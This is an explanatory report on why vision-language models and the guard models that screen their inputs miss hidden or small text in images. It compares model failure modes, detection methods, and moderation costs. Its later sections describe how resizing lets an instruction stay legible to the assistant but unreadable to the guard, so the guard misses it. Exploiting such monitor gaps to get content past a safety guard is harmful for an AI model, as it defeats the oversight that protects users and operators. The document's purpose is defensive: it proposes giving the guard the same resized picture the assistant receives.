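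The models ranked differently on Peng and colleagues' hidden-text pictures. In 561 of its 947 failures, GPT-6 Astra returned a message that it couldn't read the text or view the picture, and an operator could use such messages to flag pictures for review. Claude Opus 5 never returned such a message on the original pictures. In 437 of its 744 failures, it returned an empty answer, which is also the correct response to a picture without text.

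A model's internal activity may be a more reliable sign of misread text than its stated confidence. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on this activity to predict whether a model had misread text. They measured how often each method correctly decided to keep or withhold an answer. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to rate its own answers scored between 0.54 and 0.65 out of 1 on four benchmarks. The best internal classifiers improved on the strongest existing method by an average of 7.6%. Using them requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services don't provide.

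*Consensus Entropy* (2025) instead compares transcripts from several models and sends images they disagree on to a stronger model. This requires no training or access to the models' internals, but it misses failures when every model returns the same wrong answer or none of them detects the text. A separate check for the presence of text, like the simple classifiers Peng and colleagues trained, could catch some of those cases.

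OpenAI's default setting rejected the photograph for 215 of Vohra and Xu's 601 questions because it was too large, so it never reached the model. A moderation system should shrink such a picture, split it into tiles, or send it for review, and never treat the error as a sign that the picture is safe.

The extra work for reviewers depends on how much harmless text is hard to read. If 2% of a million pictures contain text that the system can't read, reviewers get 20,000 more pictures, mostly blurred signs, handwritten notes and the like. People who write in scripts that models read poorly would wait for review more often than others.

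### Giving the guard the picture that the assistant receives

A guard that protects an AI assistant can miss words because it receives a smaller picture than the assistant does. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels with letters 16 pixels high. According to Vohra and Xu's measurements, OpenAI's default setting keeps the photograph at full size, while Claude shrinks it to 2,212 by 1,659, leaving the letters 8.8 pixels high. A guard built on Gemma 3 would shrink the whole photograph to 896 by 896 pixels, leaving the letters 4.8 pixels high. The assistant might then follow an instruction that the guard couldn't read.

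Resizing can also change which words are legible. In İncidelen and colleagues' pictures, the sharp text is legible at 512 pixels and the soft text at 64 pixels, so a guard that received the larger version would read different words from an assistant that received the smaller one.

The remedy is to resize the picture once and give the result to both the guard and the assistant. The guard must not shrink it again, so a guard with a small input size would need the resized picture in tiles. There appears to be no published test of how many harmful requests this would catch or how it would affect false alarms. Sharing the resized picture also can't make a weak guard read text as well as a strong assistant.

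An operator could even use the assistant's own model as the guard. The guard and the assistant would then tend to fail to read the same lettering. This matters less here than on a social platform, because an assistant that can't read a request can't carry it out. On a platform, people see the original picture and can enlarge it or step back from it, so the guard has to check the original as well as smaller copies.
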